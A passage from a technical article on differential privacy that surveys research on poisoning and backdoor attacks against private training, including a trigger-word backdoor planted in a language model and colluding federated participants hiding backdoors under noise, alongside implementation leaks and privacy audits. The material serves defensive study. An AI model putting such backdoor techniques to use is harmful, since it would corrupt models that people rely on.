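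The mathematics of DP can protect against altered inputs if noise is added to the input. In randomised smoothing, the hospital makes many copies of a patient's scan, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most frequent answer. The scan plays the role of the dataset, and two scans are "neighbours" if the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes between them is at most r. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues connected this method to DP in 2019, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter soon found the exact limit for Gaussian noise.

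If the noise has standard deviation s, moving the scan by r shifts the bell curve of noisy copies by μ = r/s standard deviations. When there are two possible answers and 99% of noisy copies receive the same one, that answer remains the most common as long as r/s is below 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve's area lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and s = 0.25, the limit on r is 0.58. That covers a change of 0.1 to each of 33 pixels, but not a large visible sticker.

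Smoothing does not protect the privacy of the training patients, because the noise is never added to their records. It also slows each prediction, and the noise can hide details that a doctor needs the classifier to detect.

*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) extends the technique from test inputs to training data. The method trains many classifiers, each on a copy of the training set with some labels flipped at random, and takes their majority vote. The larger the majority, the more labels an attacker can flip without changing the answer. The random flips work like the false answers from patients' phones under local DP, but they protect a prediction from falsified labels rather than protecting patients' privacy.

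Smoothing can also be combined with DP-SGD to protect against both the planted records and the altered input in a backdoor attack, which is the main purpose of the 2026 paper. The privacy curves of training and of the noisy input combine like those of two separate releases. In the hospital example, five planted records count for 5 × 0.24 = 1.2, and a change to the scan as large as the noise's standard deviation counts for 1. Together they count for √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.56. That is below 2.33, so a prediction with 99% confidence over both kinds of noise would be safe from this attack.

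### Robust and private estimation

Statisticians had studied robust estimators, which resist bad data, long before DP existed. A single false blood pressure reading of 1,000,000 shifts the average of 60,000 patients by about 17 units but barely moves the median. In "Differential privacy and robust statistics" (2009), Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei observed that robust and private estimators both limit the influence of single records. They showed how to turn robust estimators such as the median into private ones. Before releasing a result, their method privately tests whether the dataset is far from any dataset in which one record would change the result a lot, and it returns no answer if the test fails.

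Two papers from 2023 made the connection much more general: "Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation" by Samuel Hopkins, Gautam Kamath, Mahbod Majid and Shyam Narayanan, and "From Robustness to Privacy and Back" by Hilal Asi, Jonathan Ullman and Lydia Zakynthinou. Both take any robust estimator and score each possible answer by the number of records somebody would have to change to make the estimator return it. They then draw an answer at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the score rises. Changing one patient's record changes every score by at most 1, so the result is private.

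Suppose about 1,300 patients have blood pressure readings within one unit above the hospitals' median. Raising the median by one unit then means altering about 1,300 records. An answer's score is the number of records that must be altered to make it the median. If its probability is proportional to e^(−ε · score/2), an answer one unit too high is e^−650 times as likely as the true median at ε = 1. The private median is therefore almost as accurate as the exact one.

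This direction requires more robustness when the answer consists of many numbers. Possible wrong answers multiply exponentially with the number of dimensions d, so each needs a higher score to remain unlikely. The robust estimator then has to withstand on the order of d/ε corrupted records. Calculating the scores may also take impractically long, because it requires searching altered datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient algorithms for some important cases, including the mean and covariance of data that follow a multidimensional bell curve. Neither paper provides such an algorithm for training neural networks.

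The group-privacy bound is enough to show that privacy gives some robustness to poisoning. If a private estimator with δ = 0 makes a large error with probability β on clean data, it does so with probability at most e^(kε) · β after k records change. It therefore withstands up to about (1/ε) ln(1/β) corrupted records, which is 13 at ε = 1 and β = 10^-6. To withstand 600 corrupted records, or 1% of the hospitals' data, β would have to be below e^−600.

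Asi and colleagues proved that, for low-dimensional estimates, the lowest achievable error under ε-DP is essentially the same as the lowest achievable error when an attacker corrupts about 1/ε records. That is about one record at ε = 1 and about ten at ε = 0.1. A particular private estimator can tolerate many more corrupted records. For example, if the clerk alters 600 blood pressure readings, the private median moves by only about half a unit. It inherits this robustness from the ordinary median, and ε does not measure it.

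## Differential privacy as a poisoning defence in experiments

Like the private median, DP-SGD may withstand more poisoning than its formal guarantee covers. At the hospitals' ε = 1, that guarantee covers about nine planted records at best. Ma and colleagues' attacks on simpler private learners did less damage than the theory allows. Other researchers have planted data in the private training of neural networks, and their experiments give a better idea of how many records an attack needs.

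The early experiments, from 2018 to 2022, are dated because they used small models and most of their attackers did not adapt to the defence. They still matter because the belief that DP training stops poisoning comes largely from them, and because some of them measured the effects of clipping and noise separately.

### Clipping and noise, measured separately

A model usually makes a large error on a planted record, because the record contradicts the rest of the training data. The record's gradient is therefore large and points in an unusual direction. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that the gradient of a planted record was on average 7.46 times as large as that of a clean one. With DP-SGD, the ratio fell to 1.14.

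They then tested an attack that plants records to make a model misclassify one chosen case. The planted records look normal and carry correct labels, so a person checking the data would probably accept them. The table gives the results for a simple model that sorts customers by their purchases. Accuracy lost is a share of the model's previous accuracy.

| Planted records | Training | Targets misclassified | Accuracy lost |
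|---|---|---|---|
| one | ordinary | 47% | none |
| one | clipping only | 9% | under 10% |
| several | ordinary | 100% | none |
| several | clipping only | about 95% or more | about 1% |
| several | clipping and noise | 7% | about 75% |

Clipping provided most of the protection against a single planted record. When the attacker could plant several, clipping only raised the number needed from about one per target to about five. Each planted record can still contribute a gradient as long as the clipping threshold C, and these gradients add up if they point the same way. Adding noise stopped the larger attack, but it also kept the model from learning most of what it could have learned from the honest records.

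In the hospital example, the effect of the poisoning depends heavily on how many records the clerk plants. With 60, the average lot contains fewer than one, and each planted record can contribute at most C against noise of 5.5C. With 3,000, the average lot contains 30, which together can contribute up to 30C in one direction. The planted records also push the same way at every step, while the noise changes direction each time and partly cancels out.

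Clipping and noise contributed differently in other models. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone cut the success of a single planted picture from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Clipping with moderate noise also cut it to 21%, and the model lost only 15% of its accuracy. Against an attacker who flipped labels at random to cause errors of any kind, clipping more than halved the damage and noise didn't reduce it further. Against a stronger attack of this type, tight clipping made the damage slightly worse.

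Hong and colleagues chose their settings to resist poisoning, not to reach a meaningful ε, so their results are evidence about gradient clipping and added noise more than about differential privacy. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) confirms that many poisoning attacks do much worse under clipping, but it also presents an attack designed to work despite it. An attacker who knows about the clipping can look for records whose gradients differ clearly in direction from the clean ones, since larger gradients no longer help. Early experiments probably overstated the protection somewhat because their attacks did not do this.

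### Federated learning, 2018 to 2022

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a participant can send the server any update, without having to plant records in the training data. The server averages the participants' updates, which dilutes the attacker's, so the attacker enlarges it to compensate.

A limit on the length of each update removes this advantage. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested such limits in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even when every round included one attacker who knew the limit. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise helped. Sun and colleagues called this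 combination "weak" differential privacy because it used much less noise than privacy requires.

An earlier test, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), was less encouraging. The attack still worked under DP if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The proportion of attackers may explain much of the difference between the two results, since Sun and colleagues found that the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of users were malicious.

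Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, were the first to compare these limits with DP at a meaningful ε. Their experiment had 2,400 participants holding handwritten-digit data, and 1% of them, including one attacker, took part in each round. With local DP, each participant ran DP-SGD on its own records, while with central DP, the server clipped the updates and added noise.

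| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88% | 92% |
| length limit of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| length limit of 5, slight noise | 16% | about 90% |
| length limit of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| local DP, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (they give both) |
| central DP, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| central DP, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP defends better than the earlier methods, but their figures support this only against the looser limit on update length. The tighter limit, 3, stopped the backdoor almost as well as central DP at ε = 3 and kept 12 percentage points more accuracy. DP also protects privacy, which a length limit alone barely does. In a separate experiment, a membership inference attack was right 72% of the time with only a length limit and 73% of the time without one.

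In another experiment, the attackers skipped the noise that everyone else added. The backdoor then worked better than it did without differential privacy, while the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell. The noise had obscured the honest participants' contributions but not the attackers'.

### A few dozen records, or a few thousand

Later experiments used much larger models. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to classify sentences as positive or negative. They had 67,349 training sentences and planted some that contained a meaningless trigger, "cf", and had the label the attacker wanted. The attack succeeds when the model gives that label to a new sentence containing the trigger.

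| Planted sentences | Same share of the hospitals' 60,000 records | Success without DP | Success at ε = 8 | Success at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 60 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 600 | almost 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 3,000 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

DP-SGD almost completely stopped a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned sentences, which worked nearly every time without it. Accuracy fell from 95.8% by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. With 3,367 poisoned sentences, accuracy fell by the same amounts, but DP-SGD gave no protection.

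Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, which fits the direction of the results but not their size. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection against even one planted record, yet the model resisted 67. The results at ε = 1 and ε = 8 are also very close, although the amounts of noise must differ a lot. Both findings suggest that clipping provides much of the protection, as it did for Hong and colleagues, but Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping separately.

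One experiment compared DP-SGD with ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model finds out of place. ONION reduced the attack's success to about 7% to 8% regardless of how many sentences the attacker had planted, and lowered accuracy by about two points. It removed the trigger, "cf", from every test sentence that contained it. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably be harder to filter out. DP-SGD does not need to recognise the trigger, but its protection depends on the attacker having planted few copies.

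Results were similar for images. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, added a small patch to images from one category and labelled them as another. At ε = 1, DP-SGD completely defeated the backdoor when they altered up to a tenth of the category, or about 1% of all the images, and accuracy fell by about 10%. Above that share, the attack succeeded more often as they altered more images.

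They also tested PATE, which relies on a noisy vote among teacher models, as TabPATE does. PATE resisted backdoors best without any noise, and therefore without a DP guarantee. Its resistance came from giving each teacher separate data and discarding questions on which the teachers disagreed. This is consistent with the certificates from partition voting. The best settings for DP-SGD varied. With one training method, tightening the clipping bound made the backdoor more successful over part of the range. A defender who does not know the attack cannot easily tell which bound to choose.

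Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea argued in 2021, as Razmi and colleagues report, that DP itself is not a defence against poisoning and that the benefit of DP-SGD may come from settings other than the noise. Consistent with this, Waheed and colleagues cite a finding that private models can be more susceptible than ordinary ones when both are measured against a clean ordinary model, because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. For the hospitals, those would tend to be the records of patients with unusual illnesses.

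The objection is largely right about the cause. That matters less to a hospital that only wants a sound classifier, since the hospital gets the clipping and the noise together. But it means that a low ε on a certificate is a poor guide to how many planted records a model can withstand.

### Noise that hides the attacker

In federated learning, a server can supplement DP by comparing participants' updates and discarding suspicious ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that DP interferes with this. They combined six leading defences of this kind with systems in which participants add their own noise to protect single records.

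The first experiments tested two simple attackers on MNIST at ε = 1. The first attacker did not add the required noise. Its backdoor worked almost every time when there was no other defence, but some of the defences detected and rejected its noise-free updates. The second attacker added the noise, which weakened the backdoor but also meant the defences could no longer distinguish malicious updates from honest ones. They therefore gave little extra protection and sometimes discarded honest updates instead.

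Noise can hide a backdoor without stopping it. Suppose each hospital clips its patients' gradients to length C and adds noise of 5.5C to each of 90,000 weights. The noise in one update then has a length of about 5.5C × √90,000, or 1,650C, while the 200 patients in a hospital's share of a lot contribute at most 200C. If all 200 are fabricated to push towards a backdoor, they change the distance between that hospital's update and another's by only about 0.4%, so a server that looks for outliers would be unlikely to detect them. But in the one direction that matters for the backdoor, the combined noise of all three hospitals is only 9.5C, far too little to block a push of 200C.

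Colluding participants can exploit this by making their updates look like honest noisy ones while the backdoor survives in the combined model. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues used 120 participants, of whom 30 took part in each round, and 20% of those were malicious. They tested the coordinated attack on three image datasets and one tweet dataset, with ε = 5 for MNIST and the tweets and ε = 20 for the two harder image datasets. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six defences. Attackers who followed the noise rules averaged 57.5%, and those who skipped the noise averaged 51.9%.

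These conditions favour the attacker in some respects. One malicious participant in five is a lot for a system with millions of phones. When Li and colleagues chose participants at random and made 10% malicious, the attack's success rate ranged from 81% to 98%, and at 5% it was lower and less consistent. The tweet results are also weak evidence, because those models reached only about 55% to 66% accuracy on a task with two possible answers. An ε of 20 guarantees very little privacy, but a low ε would not have helped the defenders. On MNIST, three of the six defences cut the coordinated attack's success rate to between 11% and 14% at ε = 10, when there was less noise to hide it, and none did so at ε = 5 or ε = 1.

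Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures:

- Discarding updates at random lowered the attack's success only slightly and reduced the model's accuracy more.
- A strict deadline could exclude attackers, who need extra time to coordinate. By a rough estimate, a limit of about six seconds would separate them from honest participants, but only if everyone had equally fast computers and connections. Otherwise it would exclude honest people with slow ones.
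- Extra noise added by the server, at a central ε of about 4.3, reduced the attack's success from 99.9% to 42%. It also reduced accuracy from 88% to 11%, on a task where guessing gets about 10%.

This does not contradict the earlier certificates, because here the attackers do their own clipping and add their own noise. They could not avoid the noise the server added, but honest participants had already added theirs, so both sources of noise degraded the model.

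### One liar who counts as ten

Local DP has a related weakness even when nobody trains a model. In the phone survey at ε = 1, the analyst's correction for false answers adds 1/0.462 = 2.16 to the estimate for each "yes" and subtracts 0.269/0.462 = 0.58 for every person surveyed. On average, an honest patient with diabetes therefore adds 1, and one without it adds 0. Someone who ignores the protocol and always answers "yes" adds 2.16 − 0.58, or about 1.6.

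A smaller ε requires more false answers, so the correction must be larger. At ε = 0.1, a phone reports truthfully only 52.5% of the time, each "yes" adds 20, and the liar counts as 10.5 people.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One liar who always answers "yes" counts as | 1.6 people | 10.5 people |
| 600 such liars without diabetes add | about 950 | about 6,300 |
| Typical error if everybody is honest | 235 | about 2,450 |

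The true count is 4,212. At ε = 0.1, the 600 liars, who are only 1% of the patients, would raise the estimate to about 10,500 by bypassing the phone's randomisation and reporting diabetes. Under central DP, their false claims would add 600 at any ε. The same is true under local DP if they lie about their illness but let the phone randomise the answer properly. The analyst cannot detect the bypass from a single report, because local DP requires every answer to be plausible from every patient.

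Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that manipulation affects every non-interactive local protocol, meaning one in which users send their reports without a back-and-forth with the server. When ε is small or there are many possible answers, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the users can completely hide the true distribution of answers.

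Questions with many possible answers can be much easier to poison than yes-or-no questions. Suppose each phone reports one of 1,000 diagnoses at ε = 1, using the simplest extension of randomised response. It reports the true diagnosis with probability 0.27% and each of the others with probability 0.10%. The analyst has to scale up this small difference to estimate the true counts, so one liar who always names the same diagnosis counts as about 580 people. Cheu, Smith and Ullman found that existing protocols differ greatly in their resistance to manipulation even when they are equally accurate with honest users. An organisation that chooses a protocol for accuracy alone may therefore choose one that is easy to manipulate.

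*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) finds the same weakness in model training. It tests attacks on three protocols in which participants protect their own updates. In one of them, each participant replaces every weight with one of two permitted values, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true weight. At ε = 1 the permitted values lie 2.2 times as far from the middle of the range as any true weight can, and at ε = 0.1 they lie 20 times as far. Because the protocol permits both values, a dishonest participant can choose the more harmful one instead of choosing at random.

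Wang and colleagues also tested two defences that work on the updates. Multi-Krum keeps only updates that lie close to many others, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. Attackers who adapted to these defences still significantly degraded the model. The damage is hard to repair, because participants who have used up their privacy budget cannot easily train again. The hospitals would face the same difficulty if they found a backdoor after publishing the classifier, because retraining would add to each patient's total ε.

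Cheu, Smith and Ullman conclude that organisations should be cautious with local DP, and that cryptographic ways of imitating central DP deserve more effort. Such a method would keep the answers hidden while preventing participants from choosing their own noise, so a liar would again have only one person's influence on the result.

### What to add to differential privacy

The hospitals can rely on DP against poisoning when the attacker can plant only a few records and somebody else does the clipping and adds the noise. The clerk at the first hospital fits that description if the hospital's software follows the protocol. The formal limits are useful for up to about nine planted records. For a few dozen, the experiments are encouraging, but nobody has proved that a cleverer attack would fail. Against hundreds, the hospitals need another defence.

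Checks on the data work best against large numbers of planted records, where DP stops working. Suppose someone other than the clerk compares a random 300 of the hospital's 20,000 records with appointment books and laboratory logs, and recognises every invented patient among them. The check has a 59% chance of finding at least one if the clerk has planted 60, and a 99.99% chance if the clerk has planted 600. As with any data cleaning, the checkers should judge each record separately.

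Testing the finished classifier on ordinary patients would not reveal the poisoning. In the experiments by Waheed and colleagues, the undefended models kept almost all their accuracy on clean sentences but gave the attacker's chosen output nearly every time the trigger appeared.

If a hospital itself is malicious, checks by its own staff do not help, and the other hospitals need to limit what it can contribute. How tight that limit can be depends on when the noise is added. If each hospital adds its own noise, an honest update has a length of about 1,650C, mostly noise, and the limit has to allow for that. A malicious hospital could leave out the noise and use the full length allowed for a backdoor. If the noise is added after the limit is applied, as in central DP or when the hospitals generate it jointly, the limit can be close to the length of an honest update without noise, which is at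 most 200C and much less if the patients' gradients partly cancel.

Robust aggregation goes further and ignores contributions that are far from the rest. With three hospitals, it could use the middle of the three proposed changes to each weight. If the changes are 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0, the average is 3.2 but the middle value is 0.3. This protects against one malicious hospital but not two, and the noise still lets a careful attacker keep its changes within the normal spread.

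Defences that compare or trim clients' updates conflict with secure aggregation, because the server sees only the sum of the updates. Li and colleagues point out that this disables most existing backdoor defences, including the six they tested. Secure aggregation does not remove a backdoor either, because it leaves the sum unchanged.

Sun and colleagues suggested a partial solution in 2019, in which each participant attaches a cryptographic proof that its update is within the length limit, without revealing the update. They considered making such proofs efficient an open research problem. The proofs could replace a length limit enforced by the server, but not a comparison between hospitals.

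The hospitals could also give up secure aggregation and let the server inspect the updates. If each hospital added the full noise of 5.5C, the patients' guarantee against the server would weaken modestly, from an ε of about 0.55 to 1. But the updates would be mostly noise, and the six defences failed under that condition. Three hospitals that know one another would probably gain more from auditing each other's records on site.

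## Checking that the guarantee holds in the running code

Even with honest records, the guarantee can fail if the training program differs from the procedure in the proof. The hospitals' ε = 1 applies to a procedure that includes each record in each lot independently with probability 0.01 and draws its noise from an exact bell curve. The privacy accountant calculates ε from the settings alone, so it gives ε = 1 even if the program does something different.

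### Shuffled lots

Few training programs draw each lot independently from the whole dataset. Most shuffle the records at the start of each pass and cut them into lots of equal size, because reading records in sequence is faster and graphics processors work best when every lot has the same size. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this in 2016 but assumed independent draws because they were easier to analyse. Many developers have since shuffled their data but reported the ε for independent draws.

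Shuffling can hide a patient much less well than independent draws, because every shuffled lot has exactly 600 places. If an attacker can work out how many of the other patients are in each lot, the lot with 599 must contain Ms A's record, or the blank that replaces it under the zeroing-out relation, and the attacker can ignore the other 99 lots of that pass. Under independent draws, lot sizes vary, so a lot with 599 other patients may or may not include her.

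Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared independent draws with shuffling for a single pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10^-6. With noise of σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for independent draws but above 10.994 for shuffling. Without shuffling, ε would be 10.997 against an attacker who knew which lot held the record, so shuffling added almost no protection.

The hospitals use much more noise, which narrows the gap. If an attacker knew which lot held Ms A's record in each of the 100 passes, her ε would be nearly 10, as it was for a server that chose the patients itself. Shuffling is never worse than a fixed order, so the hospitals could still claim an ε of 10, but not 1. The real figure is probably closer to 1. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues attacked classifiers of clothing pictures in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024). The developers of these classifiers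 would have reported ε = 1. The attacks gave a lower bound on ε of 3.46 with lots of 100 pictures, but only 0.96 with lots of 1,000.

Some programs shuffle badly, which makes the leak worse. They may cut the data into lots first and shuffle only the order of the lots, so the same records always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.00 for this method when the claimed ε was 0.1. This method and a similar shortcut appeared in 2.6% of the public code they searched, though that code was for ordinary training without privacy.

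In principle, a passive attacker can exploit shuffling by recording the weights after every step. In the experiments, the gap often appeared only with small lots and strong attackers, who could insert specially made gradients, as a malicious hospital could. A rival who only downloads the finished classifier would probably gain little.

The hospitals can draw the lots independently because 60,000 records fit in a computer's memory. For larger datasets, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical way to do this by spreading the work over many machines. The hospitals could also assign each record to a random lot and let the lot sizes vary. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives explicit privacy bounds for this method. Shuffling remains common, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees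 for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses it as the usual practice.

### Noise with missing values

A computer stores a number with about 16 significant digits, so it can represent only some numbers, and these lie closer together near zero. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this breaks the Laplace mechanism. Programs usually make Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random fraction and multiplying it by the scale, which skips many of the values the computer could store. As a result, adding the noise to a true count of 4,211 gives a set of possible outputs that only partly overlaps the set for 4,212. If the published figure belongs to only one of these sets, an attacker deciding between the two counts knows which is true.

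As an extreme example, if the noise were always an even number, the published count would be odd exactly when the true count was odd, however large the noise.

More noise does not help. At ε = 10^-6, with noise of scale one million, a single answer still ruled out one of two neighbouring datasets almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this flaw to attack PINQ, which adds DP noise to the answers to database queries. He asked how many records began with each character and used the exact digits of the answers to eliminate wrong counts, then repeated this for longer prefixes. With fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below 10^-6, he rebuilt a database of 18,000 records. The other three general-purpose DP systems he examined had the same flaw.

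This attacker is passive, since he only asks permitted questions and reads every digit of the answers. The remedy is to round each answer after adding the noise. Rounding only the noise beforehand can fail, because the true answer may have finer digits than the rounded noise, and the output would reveal them. Mironov's method rounds the noisy answer to a multiple of a power of two about as large as the noise scale. The hospitals' diabetes count then comes out as a whole number, and ε rises by only about 10^-10.

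Rounding can also increase the sensitivity. In one of Mironov's examples, a program adds about a billion numbers, the first large and the rest tiny and negative. Raising the first number by 1 should change the total by 1, but the total changes by 129 because the computer now rounds away every tiny number that follows. Noise scaled to a sensitivity of 1 is therefore too small to hide the change.

*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) showed that the Gaussian noise used in DP-SGD has the same weakness. The attacker is a server in federated learning that receives a noisy gradient for a batch of 64 handwritten digits. The server knows that the participant used one of two batches, which differ in one picture, and tries to work out which. It subtracts each batch's exact gradient from the noisy one and checks whether the noise generator could have produced what remains. The model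 has 26,010 parameters, so the server can repeat the check thousands of times and choose the batch that passes more often.

The server guessed correctly up to 92.56% of the time, at values of ε between 0.1 and 0.68. Even when the two batches differ by a replaced record, ε = 0.68 should limit its accuracy to about 80%. But the attack worked only when the differing picture showed a digit that appeared nowhere else in the batch. With a randomly chosen picture, it did no better than chance. The attack also needs the exact noisy gradients, so it is a greater threat to hospitals that send gradients to a curious server than to those that publish only final weights. The maintainers of Opacus, the DP training library that Jin and colleagues attacked, proposed a fix after receiving their report.

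### The time a computation takes

Some DP systems let analysts submit their own code. An analyst could write a query that counts diabetic patients but pauses for a minute whenever it reaches Ms A's record. The system adds noise to the count but not to the running time, which therefore reveals whether she is in the data. Mironov noted that PINQ and another system, Airavat, were open to this attack. The analyst is an active attacker, because the attack requires deliberately writing code that leaks information. Two other systems avoided the problem by controlling how long each query could run.

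The time needed to generate noise can also vary. To avoid the flaw that Mironov found, some libraries generate whole-number noise, for example by tossing a simulated coin until it lands heads and using the number of tosses. More tosses take longer, so the time reveals roughly how large the noise is. Jin and colleagues found that the average time rose linearly with the size of the noise in a Google library and in another research team's code.

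They then tried to tell whether one person's 5,000 credits were part of a noisy sum, using both the answer and the time. They were right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and up to 99.65% of the time at larger values up to ε = 10. This does not show that the clock helped, because an attacker without one could have done about as well by choosing whichever total, with or without the 5,000 credits, was closer to the published answer. That attacker would have been right 69.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10, and DP allows this accuracy. The timing leak is real, but an attacker would need more precise timing to benefit from it.

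This attacker can be passive, but must measure time in microseconds, for example by running programs on the same cloud machine. Nobody can time the hospitals' count if the hospitals publish it in an annual report. Timing also works poorly against DP-SGD, because one training step draws noise for thousands of weights and the attacker sees only the total time. Systems that answer live queries can generate their noise in advance or make every draw take equally long. In Jin and colleagues' test, padding the time made the computation about 10% slower.

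### Ordinary mistakes

Programmers also make plain errors. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 violations:

- SmartNoise, a library for private statistics, removed extreme values from the data and then computed a result from the original data. One extreme record could therefore change the result far more than the noise could hide.
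- Synthcity, which generates artificial records, had a setting that reduced the noise to zero.
- An engine from the company MOSTLY AI ran two noisy procedures on the same column and counted only one of them, so the real ε for that column could be twice the reported one.
- Opacus calculated the expected lot size from the exact number of records, which is private under the add-or-remove relation. This matters mainly for small datasets, and the hospitals can avoid it by entering 600 as a fixed number.

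Cebere and colleagues' tool runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy result. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but feeds it the same noisy results. Everything outside the noise steps should be identical, and the input to each noise step should differ by no more than the program's declared sensitivity. If either check fails, the tool reports the step that went wrong. It found no errors in the DP-SGD code of JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two Google libraries. They warn that this does not prove the code correct, because a bug may appear only on datasets they did not try.

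A passive attacker can often exploit such bugs without knowing about them, because the published result simply has less noise than the hospitals think.

### A privacy audit, step by step

A privacy audit can detect a broken guarantee without anyone reading the code. It uses membership inference in reverse, turning an attack's error rates into a lower bound on the real ε. The procedure is as follows:

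1. Choose a record that the model is likely to treat unusually, such as a mislabelled picture. Auditors call it a canary.
2. Train many models on the dataset with the canary and equally many on the dataset without it.
3. Measure each model's error on the canary, and guess "in the data" if the error is below a threshold. Choose the canary and the threshold using other models, so that luck in choosing them does not affect the result.
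4. Count how often the guess is right for models trained with the canary (the TPR) and wrong for models trained without it (the FPR).
5. Calculate the lower bound, ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose the hospitals' auditor reaches a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 1%. If we ignore δ and sampling error, ε must be at least ln(30%/1%) ≈ 3.4. A claim of ε = 1 would be false, since it allows a TPR of at most 2.7% at that FPR. To account for sampling error, suppose the auditor trained 1,000 models of each kind. With 95% confidence, the TPR is then at least 27.2% and the FPR at most 1.8%, which still gives an ε of at least 2.7.

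*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 on MNIST's 60,000 digit images. The team added one mislabelled picture with a checkerboard pattern in its corner, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second as trained on the picture, so the real ε was almost certainly above 2.79. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim.

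The cause was a misplaced division. The program divided each record's gradient by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping it. The developers then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again when they set the noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar earlier errors. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise.

Audits easily find large errors like this one. If a bug removed the hospitals' noise completely, a good attack would make no mistakes, and an auditor could use 20 models of each kind to show that ε is at least 1.6. A bug that only halved the noise would raise the real ε to about 2.2 and be much harder to find. At an FPR of 1%, an ideal attacker would reach a TPR of only 3.2%, so an auditor using the formula in step 5 would need about 30,000 models of each kind to refute ε = 1.

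An auditor who compares the whole privacy curve needs far fewer trained models than one who checks only ε and δ. Halving the noise doubles the μ of Gaussian DP from 0.24 to 0.48, and an ideal attacker could detect that change with a few hundred models trained with the target record and a few hundred trained without it. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, auditing the whole curve caught a program whose noise was biased, while auditing ε and δ alone missed it.

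### How realistic the worst case is

An audit may find a small ε only because its attack was weak. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversary Instantiation* by running six increasingly powerful attackers against the same DP-SGD training. The table gives the results that they state as numbers in the text.

| What the attacker can do | Measured ε |
|---|---|
| query the final model about an ordinary record | 0.31 when the proven ε was 4 (small colour photographs) |
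| plant one crafted record and see the final model | higher than for an ordinary record |
| plant one crafted record and see the model after every step | 0.25 when the proven ε was 2 (shopping records) |
| replace the planted record at every step | 0.37 when the proven ε was 2 (shopping records) |
| insert a gradient directly | higher than with planted records |
| insert a gradient and write all the other records | 3.6 when the proven ε was 4 |

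On MNIST at ε = 2, the weakest attacker did no better than chance, while the leakage measured with the strongest attacker essentially reached the proven bound. Better accounting therefore cannot lower the ε of DP-SGD without further assumptions about the attacker.

The strongest attacker is unrealistic. It chose a dataset that the untrained model already labelled perfectly and set the learning rate to zero, so the model never changed. Other records' gradients normally make the attack somewhat harder, but this setup removed that effect. A rival who downloads the hospitals' classifier is much closer to the attacker in the first row of the table.

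A malicious hospital is closer to the fifth row, since it sees every intermediate model and can send any gradient it likes. Nasr and colleagues also found that once the attacker could insert gradients, writing all the other records helped the attack only slightly. Hiding the intermediate models gave little protection, because an attacker with a planted record learned almost as much from the final model alone. When Feng and Tramèr corrupted the pretrained weights, queries to the final model were enough to come close to the limit. The hospitals therefore shouldn't count on a large safety margin if one of them cheats.

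### Audits of large models

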